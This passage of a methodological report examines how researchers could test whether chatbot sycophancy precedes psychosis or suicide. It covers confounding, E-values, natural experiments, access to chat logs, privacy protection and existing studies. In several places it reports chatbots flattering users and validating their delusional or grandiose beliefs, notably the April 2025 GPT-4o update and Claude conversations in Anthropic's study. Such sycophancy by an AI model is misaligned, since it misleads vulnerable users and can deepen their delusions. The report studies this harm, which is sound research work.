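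Investigators would need labels for every week in which exposure could matter, a period far longer than four weeks. In a case-control study, they would estimate the exposure probabilities from the controls, since cases are heavily over-represented. The weights also become unstable when nearly everyone with a given history has the same exposure. If 99% of poor sleepers received heavy endorsement, each of the few who did not would count as 100 people. Weighting can't correct for anything the investigators haven't measured. They can tell from message times that a user was awake at four in the morning, but not that someone slept badly without opening the chatbot.

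### Studying only heavy users

Restricting a study to heavy users might seem to make people more comparable, but it can create a false link of its own:

endorsement → heavy use ← early illness

Suppose that 10% of users receive heavy endorsement, 2% have an early illness, and the two are unrelated. Half of the people with either or both become heavy users, compared with 5% of everyone else. Among heavy users, 2% of those who received endorsement are ill, compared with 17% of those who did not, because illness is one of the main reasons the second group uses the chatbot so much. In a study of heavy users alone, endorsement would therefore appear to protect against illness.

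Studying only people involved in lawsuits has the opposite effect and exaggerates the link between shocking replies and harm.

### Safety messages that follow a crisis

The diagram for crisis-line messages, which chatbots send to people already in danger, is simple:

safety message ← suicidal crisis → suicide attempt

Suppose that 10,000 of a million users tell the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and that it sends a message recommending a crisis line to 8,000 of them and to nobody else. Without the message, 1% of these users attempt suicide, and the message reduces this to 0.8%. The risk among the other 990,000 users is 0.01%. There are then 64 attempts among the 8,000 who received the message and 119 among the 992,000 who did not. The message appears to multiply the risk by 67, although it prevents a fifth of the attempts that its recipients would otherwise have made.

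Comparing only users who disclosed suicidal thoughts gives the correct ratio of 0.8 in this example. In real logs, the chatbot may send the message more often to people who describe their thoughts in more alarming terms. Investigators would then also have to compare disclosures of similar severity.

A developing crisis can change which chatbot model a person is talking to. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ChatGPT system that automatically moves some sensitive conversations, particularly those involving emotional distress, to specific reasoning models. These models could appear unusually often in logs just before a crisis, even if they handle such conversations better than the models they replace.

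### How strong a confounder would have to be

The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an entire association. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a risk ratio (RR) above 1, and accepts an odds ratio in its place when the outcome is uncommon:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the invented study, this is 3.86 + √(3.86 × 2.86) = 7.2. The true ratio could be 1 if an unmeasured confounder were 7.2 times as common among exposed users as among unexposed users and also multiplied the risk of admission by 7.2. If one of these numbers were lower, the other would have to be higher. For example, a confounder only 4.5 times as common among exposed users would have to multiply the risk by 21.

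The E-value for the lower limit of the 95% interval, 2.83, is 5.1. A confounder associated with both the exposure and the outcome by risk ratios of 5.1 each could move the interval to include 1, so the study would no longer rule out chance.

The formula comes from a bound in Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*. If a confounder is a times as common among exposed users and multiplies the risk by b, it can inflate the ratio by at most

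(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

In the invented example, early symptoms are 8 times as common among exposed users (12% against 1.5%) and multiply the risk by 30. Both numbers exceed the E-value of 7.2, and confounding this strong could inflate the ratio by a factor of up to 240/37 = 6.5, more than enough to explain the observed 3.86. But that bound assumes the worst case, in which every exposed user has the symptoms. The actual inflation was 3.12, which left a ratio of 1.24. A confounder can't explain the whole association if its associations with exposure and outcome are both weaker than the E-value, but it may not do so even if both are stronger.

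VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, give no cut-off for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on which confounders a study has already measured. They recommend reporting E-values for both the estimate and its confidence interval, naming likely confounders, and comparing the E-value with the known strength of similar factors. They also warn that if three or four important confounders are known but unmeasured, the data probably can't give a reasonable estimate. Chat logs are a poor measure of early illness, sleep loss, drug use and life events, so a study based only on them would have at least that many unmeasured confounders, and an E-value of 7.2 would be little reassurance.

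The E-value also doesn't give the probability that such a confounder exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes estimating that probability directly. This requires investigators to state how strong they think the confounding is likely to be, which for early illness again depends on the uncertain multiplier.

### Negative controls

Investigators can also look for confounding with a negative control, a comparison in which they are confident there is no causal effect. Any link in that comparison must then come from chance or bias.

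In the invented study, asking for recipes between two and five in the morning could serve as a negative control exposure. Recipes don't cause psychosis, but sleep loss and early illness could both lead people to ask for them at night. If these requests had an odds ratio of 2.5 for admission with psychosis, investigators should suspect that the same factors explain part of the odds ratio of 3.86 for endorsement.

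Admission for alcohol withdrawal could serve as a negative control outcome. Isolation, drug use and life events could all raise the risk of such an admission, but a chatbot that endorses implausible beliefs probably does not. A link between heavy endorsement and these admissions would suggest that those factors are distorting the main result.

A negative control only detects confounding that it shares with the main comparison. Alcohol withdrawal has little to do with the prodrome, so an odds ratio of 1 for it would not rule out early illness as an explanation. Investigators also can't correct for confounding by dividing 3.86 by 2.5, because sleep loss may affect recipe requests more or less strongly than it affects endorsement.

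### Model updates as natural experiments

When a company changes its chatbot for everyone, users' exposure can change for reasons unrelated to their health. Researchers call this a natural experiment. The best-known candidate is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update rolled out between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, so users had little chance to seek it out or avoid it.

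The full update was therefore in place for everyone for only about two days, over one weekend, which is too short for a study of psychosis. The invented platform's users have fewer than two admissions in an average weekend, and an illness that began that weekend might not lead to an admission for months.

The time between the update and its rollback may be long enough to study messages. Investigators could check whether users' delusional messages were more common that weekend than on the weekends before and after, and whether they became less common after the rollback. Slowly developing illnesses in individual users could not explain a rise and fall on the same dates across the platform. This would test the chatbot's influence on users better than the model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to harmed users' logs. However, news about the update could also have changed what people wrote.

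Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues had onset dates for 86 of their 185 reports, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. They note the sycophantic update, but also that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in the same month and that chatbot use was growing. The reporting form also opened only in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent harm.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 Reddit posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about emotional attachment to it began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. However, the analysis allowed trends to change only on the dates of twelve major releases, so it would assign a change that began between releases to one of those dates. The researchers make no formal causal claim, partly because other features arrived around the same time.

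Do and colleagues list the April 2025 update among 30 changes to chatbots, and analyse Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend past the date of a change and measures how far the later data depart from it. On average, the odds that a post or comment expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, though the 95% interval included no change. But the researchers included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction or cut off access to a companion entirely, which made a rise in distress more likely from the outset. The results are also averages across very different events, many of which took something away from users, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a more sycophantic model.

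*Large Language Lovers* (2026) uses the same method for the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. None of these studies compares hospital admissions or deaths before, during and after the April 2025 update.

Withdrawing a model can also cause distress. If crises increased after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, grief over losing GPT-4o could hide a benefit from less endorsement. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), backlash against the change led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users. After that, comparing users of the two models would partly compare people who paid with people who did not.

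A company could make a cleaner comparison by giving different versions to similar users at the same time. Suppose the invented platform assigned a more agreeable version to half its users for a year, according to the last digit of their account number, and this raised the share exposed to heavy endorsement from 10% to 20%. If endorsement multiplied the risk by 3.86, there would be about 183 admissions in that half, compared with 150 in the other. If it multiplied the risk by only 1.24, there would be about 153. Early illness would be equally common in both halves, apart from chance, so it could not explain the difference.

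Even then, a million users would not be enough. A comparison of 183 admissions with 150 gives a ratio of only 1.22, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.51, because the new version changes exposure for only one user in ten. A company the size of OpenAI has far more users, and it already runs such comparisons. Before the April 2025 launch, it gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, based on measures such as their ratings and how much they used the chatbot.

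## Getting access to chat logs while protecting users

OpenAI can test an update on some of its users because it already holds their conversations. Outside investigators have to get logs from users, from a company or through the law, and each route yields logs from different people.

| Route | Whose logs | Who agrees | Who controls the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Volunteers | Each user | The researchers |
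| Analysis inside the company | Every account | Usually nobody, beyond accepting the terms of use | The company |
| Secure research environment | Every account that investigators can link to health records | An ethics committee or data authority, sometimes each user | The researchers, after a privacy check |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | European users of the largest services | A national regulator | The researchers, under the regulator's conditions |
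| Court disclosure | People in a lawsuit, or a sample that a judge orders | A judge | The court and the lawyers |

### Data donation

In data donation, users export their chat logs and give them to researchers with consent. ChatGPT has an export function, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, so researchers don't need the company to agree to share the logs. A separate right to move data between services covers only what the user provided, so it may not include the chatbot's replies, which researchers need to study endorsement. Exports also leave out conversations the user has deleted.

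The main weakness is that users decide for themselves whether to donate. Suppose 40% of the exposed cases on the invented platform donate their logs, because they blame the chatbot and want it investigated, while 20% of everyone else does. Researchers would receive logs from 36 exposed and 42 unexposed cases, and from 24 exposed and 216 unexposed controls. The odds ratio would be (36 × 216) / (42 × 24) = 7.7, twice the true figure. This worry is realistic because donors on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, differed from non-donors.

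Software can make donation less intrusive by labelling the messages on the user's own device and sending researchers only the counts. More people might then agree to donate, but a model small enough to run on a phone would probably make more labelling errors than a larger one.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues propose recruiting donors through clinics. Clinicians would file a short report whenever they suspect that a chatbot played a part in an episode, and invite the patient to donate the transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to admissions, compulsory treatment, medication changes and self-harm. Patients in this pool could also join supervised experiments with more and less sycophantic chatbots. However, like the record searches in Denmark and at Vanderbilt, this scheme would find only cases in which someone had already blamed the chatbot. Inviting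 every newly admitted patient who uses a chatbot would avoid this problem.

UCSF has announced a study with Stanford University that would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Sarma hopes to find markers that predict an acute crisis, which companies could use to restrict access to a chatbot or to alert a child's parents. The undated announcement gives the launch date only as "later this year", so it is unclear whether the study has begun. The researchers could compare a patient's weeks before a crisis with the same patient's calmer weeks, but because all the participants will be patients, they would need other users' logs to find out how many false alarms a marker would cause.

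### Analysis inside the company

A chatbot company can study every account, including those of people who would never volunteer. But it decides what to publish, and because it doesn't normally have hospital records, it has to infer harm from the conversations.

People at OpenAI already read some of the conversations that its software flags. The Pulitzer Center's account of this work describes Sarah, who used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, when a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the parent a warning, which does not include the conversation.

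The chats that reach these reviewers would make a poor list of cases. Brinsa describes an October 2026 test in which the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, asked the same 30 high-risk questions from four teenage accounts in different countries. The British and Irish parents received warnings about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian parents received none. Testers at another organisation found that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. If that is how the system works, users with long logs of sensitive chats are more likely to be on the list, and a study that drew its cases from the list would find that such logs precede harm.

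OpenAI also pays for outside research. *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a $5 million programme on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with awards of up to $1 million and decisions due by 13 November 2026. OpenAI's own researchers and advisers choose the projects. The company encourages grantees to publish but doesn't require them to do so or to register their hypotheses in advance. It wants an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, when a team that needed ethics approval, health records and teenagers' logs would probably have little to report.

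Researchers are also trying to organise independently of the companies. The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October 2026, with more than 75 academics expected. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that participants agreed on seven research areas, including mental illness, crises and deaths, and on a plan for shared research infrastructure. If that infrastructure included a secure store of logs from several companies, investigators could follow people who switch between chatbots. Because several of the coalition's backers are campaign groups, the coalition would also need rules to protect findings that those groups might not welcome.

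### Legal access in the European Union

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest online services. Paragraph 12 lets them collect publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations. A study of precursors would therefore need paragraph 4, which lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data to study "systemic risks".

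ChatGPT came under these rules on 31 August 2026, when the EU designated it a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being.

It is still unclear whether researchers will get access to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its user base, and that many conversations never involve a web search. The EU designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, so it might treat ChatGPT's chat function as outside the designation too. But OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen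 and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one. If regulators disagree, researchers might receive only conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, which may exclude those of a user who spends three weeks discussing a secret mission with it.

Applicants who request personal data must also show that they comply with the GDPR, which requires a formal impact assessment when the risk to people is high, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment, according to *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025) by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis. OpenAI can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. A successful applicant would get only OpenAI's data, and would need separate permission under national law to link it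 to hospital admissions.

### Courts, regulators and a bankruptcy

In a lawsuit over a death, the two sides can obtain the dead person's chat log, but they have no reason to collect logs from unharmed users. In a copyright case, by contrast, an American judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Researchers could use a sample like that to estimate how often ChatGPT affirms people in general, but they couldn't follow one user over four weeks because the sample consists of separate conversations. The publishers' lawyers also can't share it with epidemiologists.

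Regulators can also compel companies to answer questions. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information, including statistics on sensitive conversations with minors. Such statistics could show how common these conversations are, but not which users later came to harm.

Chat logs can pass to a new owner when a chatbot company goes bankrupt. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It put its platform up for sale with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale also included location-related data and the risk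 scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. Yet the chatbot had told users that it wouldn't share their conversations without permission, according to a government filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it as lead bidder, made the first offer, of $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the offer depended on a court order to transfer the chats without further consent from users. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that the same company won the auction with a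 bid of more than $32 million. Chat histories will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, but the data of users under 18 will not. The court has not yet approved the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

The sale could damage later research even if the new owner cooperates. People who learn that a stranger may own their conversations have a reason to delete them, and those who confided the most have the strongest reason. The new owner also couldn't supply the minors' logs for a study of teenagers.

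### People who have died and minors

A study of suicide needs logs from people who can no longer consent. The GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, but EU countries can set their own rules, and Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. Relatives can donate a log if they know the account exists and can open it.

Comparing logs donated by relatives of people who died with logs donated by living controls creates a bias. Living users can delete embarrassing conversations before donating, while relatives may hand over everything they find. The logs of people who died would then contain more intimate material, even if both groups had used the chatbot in the same way. Investigators can avoid this bias by getting both groups' logs directly from the company, if an ethics committee allows it.

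Research with minors normally requires a parent's permission, and asking for it can reveal that the child confides in a chatbot. Mitch Prinstein, one of the coalition's founders, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils and told NPR that children were using chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers". Teenagers who have more to hide are therefore less likely to take part. An ethics committee can sometimes waive parental permission, and has a stronger case for doing so when researchers will see only labels and counts.

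A company may not know which of its users are minors. OpenAI estimates users' ages and moves those it believes are under 18 to a restricted version of ChatGPT, but the estimates will be wrong for some minors and some adults. Hospital records contain a date of birth, which is another reason to link them to chat logs.

### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting names, addresses and phone numbers from a long conversation does not make it anonymous, because ordinary details can identify someone in combination. Suppose a user mentions over several weeks that she is a nurse, lives in a certain town, has twins and lost her brother last year. Suppose also that her country has 10 million adults, of whom one in 100 is a nurse, one in 500 lives in that town and one in 100 has twins. If those three details are unrelated, only about two people fit them all, and almost certainly only one of those two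 lost a brother last year.

AOL, an American internet company, made this mistake in 2006 when it published the search histories of about 650,000 people with numbers in place of names. Reporters at the New York Times traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly through her searches for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname. Chat logs contain far more detail than search histories. Rottenberg's logs included cover letters, which normally describe a person's education and career, and the Danish man uploaded 200 pages of his diary. Users also write about partners, patients and colleagues, who never gave consent.

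Removing every revealing detail from a chat log would ruin it for research. If a nurse comes to believe that her dead brother is sending her messages through the ward's monitors, an annotator has to see that belief to judge whether the chatbot endorsed it. Investigators therefore need to store the text securely and release only results.

### A protected study, step by step

In the hypothetical study, accounts could be matched to patients by a linkage body, an organisation independent of both the platform and the investigators.

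1. The investigators publish their definitions of harm and exposure and the list of results they intend to release. An ethics committee and the data protection authority approve the plan.
2. The platform gives each user a random code and sends the linkage body the codes with names, dates of birth and email addresses. The health service does the same for everyone on its books, so that being on its list reveals nothing about a person's health. Neither sends conversations or diagnoses.
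3. The linkage body matches the two lists, sends the pairs of codes to a secure research environment and deletes the names.
4. The health service sends the dates of psychosis admissions to the secure environment under its own codes. The investigators identify the 300 cases there and draw 1,200 controls.
5. The platform sends in conversations under its codes, without learning which users are cases.
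6. An LLM annotator labels the messages inside the environment, on computers with no connection to the internet. Approved staff check a sample from both groups by hand.
7. A program reduces each log to one row, containing a code, case or control status, the matched set and whether the person was exposed. The investigators delete the text on a date fixed in advance.
8. Someone outside the team checks the results, and only counts leave the environment.

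Users in this study are pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because the platform replaced each name with a code that it could reverse.

If the investigators asked the platform for 1,500 specific logs in the fifth step, the platform would learn that one in five of those users had been in hospital with psychosis. They could hide the 1,500 in a list of 30,000 users, which would lower the share of cases to 1%, but that is still more than 30 times the share on the whole platform. It would be better for the platform to send everyone's logs encrypted and for the environment to decrypt only the ones the study needs. The platform would then learn nothing about who is ill, although a breach could expose far more people.

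Linkage also fails for some accounts, because many people open them with a nickname and a spare email address. If the linkage body could match only 60% of accounts, and every account were equally likely to be matched, the investigators would have 180 cases and 720 controls. The odds ratio would still be about 3.86, but the 95% interval would widen from 2.83–5.26 to 2.58–5.76. Controls would also have to come from the matched accounts, since an unmatched user could never have been counted as a case.

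False matches instead weaken the measured association. If 30 of the 300 apparent cases were really other people, with the same 10% exposure as the controls, about 84 of the 300 would be exposed and the odds ratio would fall to 3.5.

Deleting the text also has a drawback, because nobody can relabel the messages if someone later finds that the annotator mislabelled sarcasm. The investigators could instead keep the text encrypted until another team has repeated the analysis.

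### Clio and summaries of topics

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to study conversations without having staff read them. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and a program groups similar summaries into clusters. The model then writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio drops clusters with too few separate users or conversations, and the model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify someone.

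Anthropic tested these protections, but they carry no mathematical guarantee. Suppose a cluster needed at least 100 users to appear. Someone who suspected that a neighbour was discussing a rare illness with Claude could open 99 accounts and have similar conversations. If a cluster about the illness then appeared, they would know that at least one other person had been discussing it.

In 2025, Google researchers addressed this kind of weakness with Urania, a system that produces similar summaries under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Another Google system has a language model answer fixed questions about each record inside sealed hardware, and releases only counts with random noise added. This is close to what a study of precursors needs if the model's question is whether a reply endorses an implausible belief.

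Summaries of topics can't replace users' histories, however. Suppose chatbots on each of two platforms send 1,000 endorsing messages in a week. On one platform, 1,000 users receive one message each, so nobody has a heavy-endorsement week, while on the other, 50 users receive 20 each, so all 50 do. A summary of topics could look identical for both platforms.

A case-control study also requires data on which conversations belong to the same person, when they took place and whether that person was later harmed. Clio's published output contains none of this. Its thresholds would tend to remove the most relevant conversations, since a minimum of 100 users would exclude a cluster of 40 users with the same rare delusion. A company could label accounts and follow them over time, but it would then be keeping a sensitive record on each user and would need the protections described above.

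### Differential privacy and the two-by-two table

Even a table of counts can reveal something about one person. Suppose the investigators publish a table with 90 exposed cases, a woman withdraws from the study, and the revised table has 89. Anyone who knows she withdrew now knows that she was in hospital with psychosis and had a heavy-endorsement week.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the counts. A privacy budget, written ε, sets how much protection people get. For any possible result,

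probability of the result with her data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without her data

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller budget means stronger protection. With a budget of 1, no result can be more than e = 2.7 times as likely because she took part. Someone who had thought it equally likely that she was in the study or not could become at most 73% sure.

A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. If adding or removing one person changes one count by 1, the standard deviation of the noise is

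√2 / ε

With a privacy budget of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Each person falls into only one of the table's four cells, so adding this much noise to all four counts stays within the budget. The published number of exposed cases might be 89 or 92 instead of 90. That number already has a standard deviation of about 8 from chance, so the noise adds little uncertainty. The 95% interval for the odds ratio changes from 2.83–5.26 to about 2.82–5.28.

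Testing many patterns uses up the budget. Each person appears once in every pattern's table, so the budget of 1, split evenly across 100 tables, leaves 0.01 for each.

| Patterns released | Budget for each | Standard deviation of the noise on each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 141 |

With five patterns, the interval for heavy endorsement would widen to about 2.66–5.59, which is still useful. With 100 patterns, the noise would hide the result completely. The published number of exposed cases would be negative in about a fifth of tables, and at least one of the four counts would be negative in more than a third.

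A slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit, reduces the noise for 100 patterns from 141 to about 42, still nearly half of the 90 exposed cases. Investigators would do better to explore many patterns inside the secure environment and release only a few. But if they choose which ones to release by looking at the data, the choice also reveals something about the data and needs a share of the privacy budget.

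Adjusting for confounders also makes the noise matter more. If the investigators divide users into 20 groups by age, sex and earlier hours of use, each person falls into only one cell, so the noise on each count stays at 1.4, but the average group has only 4.5 exposed cases.

A matched analysis can require more noise. The investigators might publish how many sets had an exposed case and one exposed control, how many had an exposed case and two exposed controls, and so on. Replacing one control can move a set from one count to another. This changes two counts, so the noise must double, to a standard deviation of 2.8. If the same person could appear in three sets, six changes would be possible and the standard deviation would be 8.5. The privacy guarantee has to cover this worst case, even though few users would be drawn twice from a million. The investigators can limit the noise by allowing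 each person into only one set, which would barely affect the odds ratio on a platform of this size.

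## What studies with a comparison have found

No published study appears to have compared the chat logs of harmed users with those of unharmed users from the same platform, or harmed users' last sessions with their own earlier ones. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had all reported harm. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* compares groups of patients, but the Vanderbilt researchers had only clinicians' notes, not the conversations.

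Headlines can give a different impression. In an October Futurism article, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users*, Dupré (2026) writes that new research finds chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms. The paper the article covers, in *JMIR Mental Health*, draws on existing research, so it can't provide the missing comparison.

The comparisons that do exist concern milder outcomes in ordinary users, or the behaviour of chatbots in tests without a real user.

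### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. 237 of them also donated their chats, a total of 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

The share of people found to use the app for companionship depended heavily on how the researchers measured it. Companionship was the main reason for using chatbots for 11.8% of participants, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot. Among participants who donated their conversations, 92.9% had at least one that a language model classified as companionship. A study that relied on a single survey question would therefore count many exposed people as unexposed.

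All three measures of companionship went with lower well-being, which the researchers scored from six questions on matters such as life satisfaction and loneliness.

| Measure of companionship | Coefficient for well-being | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for using chatbots | −0.48 | −0.70 to −0.25 |
| User's own description of the chatbot | −0.32 | −0.47 to −0.17 |
| Share of donated sessions | −0.27 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

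For comparison, the coefficient for being single was −0.47 in the first of these analyses.

In both analyses of the full survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, and the donated chats showed no clear link either way. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was wider among intensive users. Judging from their coefficients, the gap was wider because more intensive use went with higher well-being among the other users, not with lower well-being among companionship users. Each extra point of intensity went with 0.30 more well-being for the other users and practically no change for companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01).

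Self-disclosure shows a clearer pattern. Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, each extra point of willingness to confide was associated with well-being 0.30 lower (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). But neither this result nor the one for intensity held up when the researchers identified companionship use from participants' own descriptions. In the donated chats, the result for intensity was also unclear, and the model for self-disclosure produced no estimate.

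The researchers also tested whether the link between companionship and well-being differs for people who have few close friends and relatives, and found no evidence that it does. They report that any difference is too small to matter (less than 0.10 in either direction), but this is hard to reconcile with their 95% interval, which runs from −0.14 to 0.28.

The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show which came first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may seek companionship from chatbots. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months and found signs of influence in both directions. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did so may have become lonelier.

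The donated chats also show roughly how common some candidate precursors are among people who weren't recruited because they had been harmed. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of sessions, and dark or risky role-play in 30.7%. Romance can hardly be a useful warning sign on an app where it is this common, but it might be one on ChatGPT, which people mostly use for other things.

### Who donated their chats

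The donors were not typical of the people surveyed. The supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), reports that single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating. Long-standing users and people who confided more in chatbots were also more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely. The supplement's text says that donors used chatbots more intensively, but in its regression table each extra point of intensity was associated with 43% lower odds of donating.

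Whether people donated therefore depended on both how they used chatbots and how they felt. This can create or hide a link between chatbot use and feelings, just as studying only heavy users can.

The researchers tried to correct for this with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and adjusts the main result to account for it. They based that estimate on age, gender, relationship status and length of time on the app, but left out self-disclosure, intensity and well-being, which were all clearly linked to donating. A Heckman model can allow for omitted factors, but it works best with a variable that affects whether people donate and has no other connection with their well-being. Here, every variable in the donation part of the model also appears in the well-being part, so the correction depends on assumptions about the statistical distribution of whatever the model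 omits. Future studies could provide a suitable variable by offering randomly chosen users a larger payment for their logs.

### Companies' analyses of their own logs

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used software to look for emotional cues in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues, and very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence on the chatbot.

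Dependence is closer to harm than emotional language is, but the researchers had no record of who later became ill. Their finding that a few users produce most of the emotional conversation still matters for case-control design. If that pattern holds, a random sample of controls will include few of these users, so investigators will need many controls to estimate how common such use is.

Anthropic studied a pattern closer to a delusional spiral in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's view of reality, values or actions. They estimate that about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of the worst examples, Claude emphatically validated users' beliefs about persecution or a grandiose identity.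 Users also gave better ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so training a chatbot on ratings alone might encourage the behaviour.

One in 1,300 conversations is a high rate compared with that of severe harm. If each of the invented platform's million users had ten conversations a week, there would be about 7,700 such conversations weekly, compared with about six admissions with psychosis. Even if every admission followed one of these conversations, very few of the conversations would be followed by an admission.

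Anthropic assessed "potential" from the text alone and did not follow the users to find out whether they came to believe anything false. Its study can supply a denominator for a pattern, which the studies of harmed users lack, but it has no cases, meaning users known to have been harmed.

### Randomised trials

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial that gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups of about 109 people.

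Participants assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended conversations, but tended to become less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This doesn't fit well with the idea that confiding in a chatbot is simply a step towards harm. The voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage was smaller among heavy users.

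The best-known result of Fang and colleagues' trial is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result has the same weakness as a survey, which is that lonely people may have talked to the chatbot for longer because they were already lonely. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without one.

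Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more directly, in trials with 3,532 people. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. By varying its strength or reversing it, the team made the same model seek a relationship with the user to different degrees. They also assigned people to emotional or political conversations, and to a chatbot that did or did not personalise its replies. Some participants had 20 daily sessions.

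People liked moderately relationship-seeking chatbots best and became most attached to them. The researchers assigned the chatbot's behaviour at random, so that behaviour caused these differences. A month of use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health. Whether this kind of attachment ever leads to a crisis is unknown.

If attachment is strongest with moderately affectionate chatbots, counting only users of the most affectionate chatbots as exposed would put many of the most attached people in the unexposed group. Investigators should compare several levels of exposure before choosing a single cut-off.

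### Why trials measure mild outcomes

Trials measure loneliness and attachment because severe harm is too rare. At the invented platform's rate of 300 admissions per million users a year, a four-week trial with 981 people would expect

981 × (300 / 1,000,000) × (28 / 365) = 0.02 admissions

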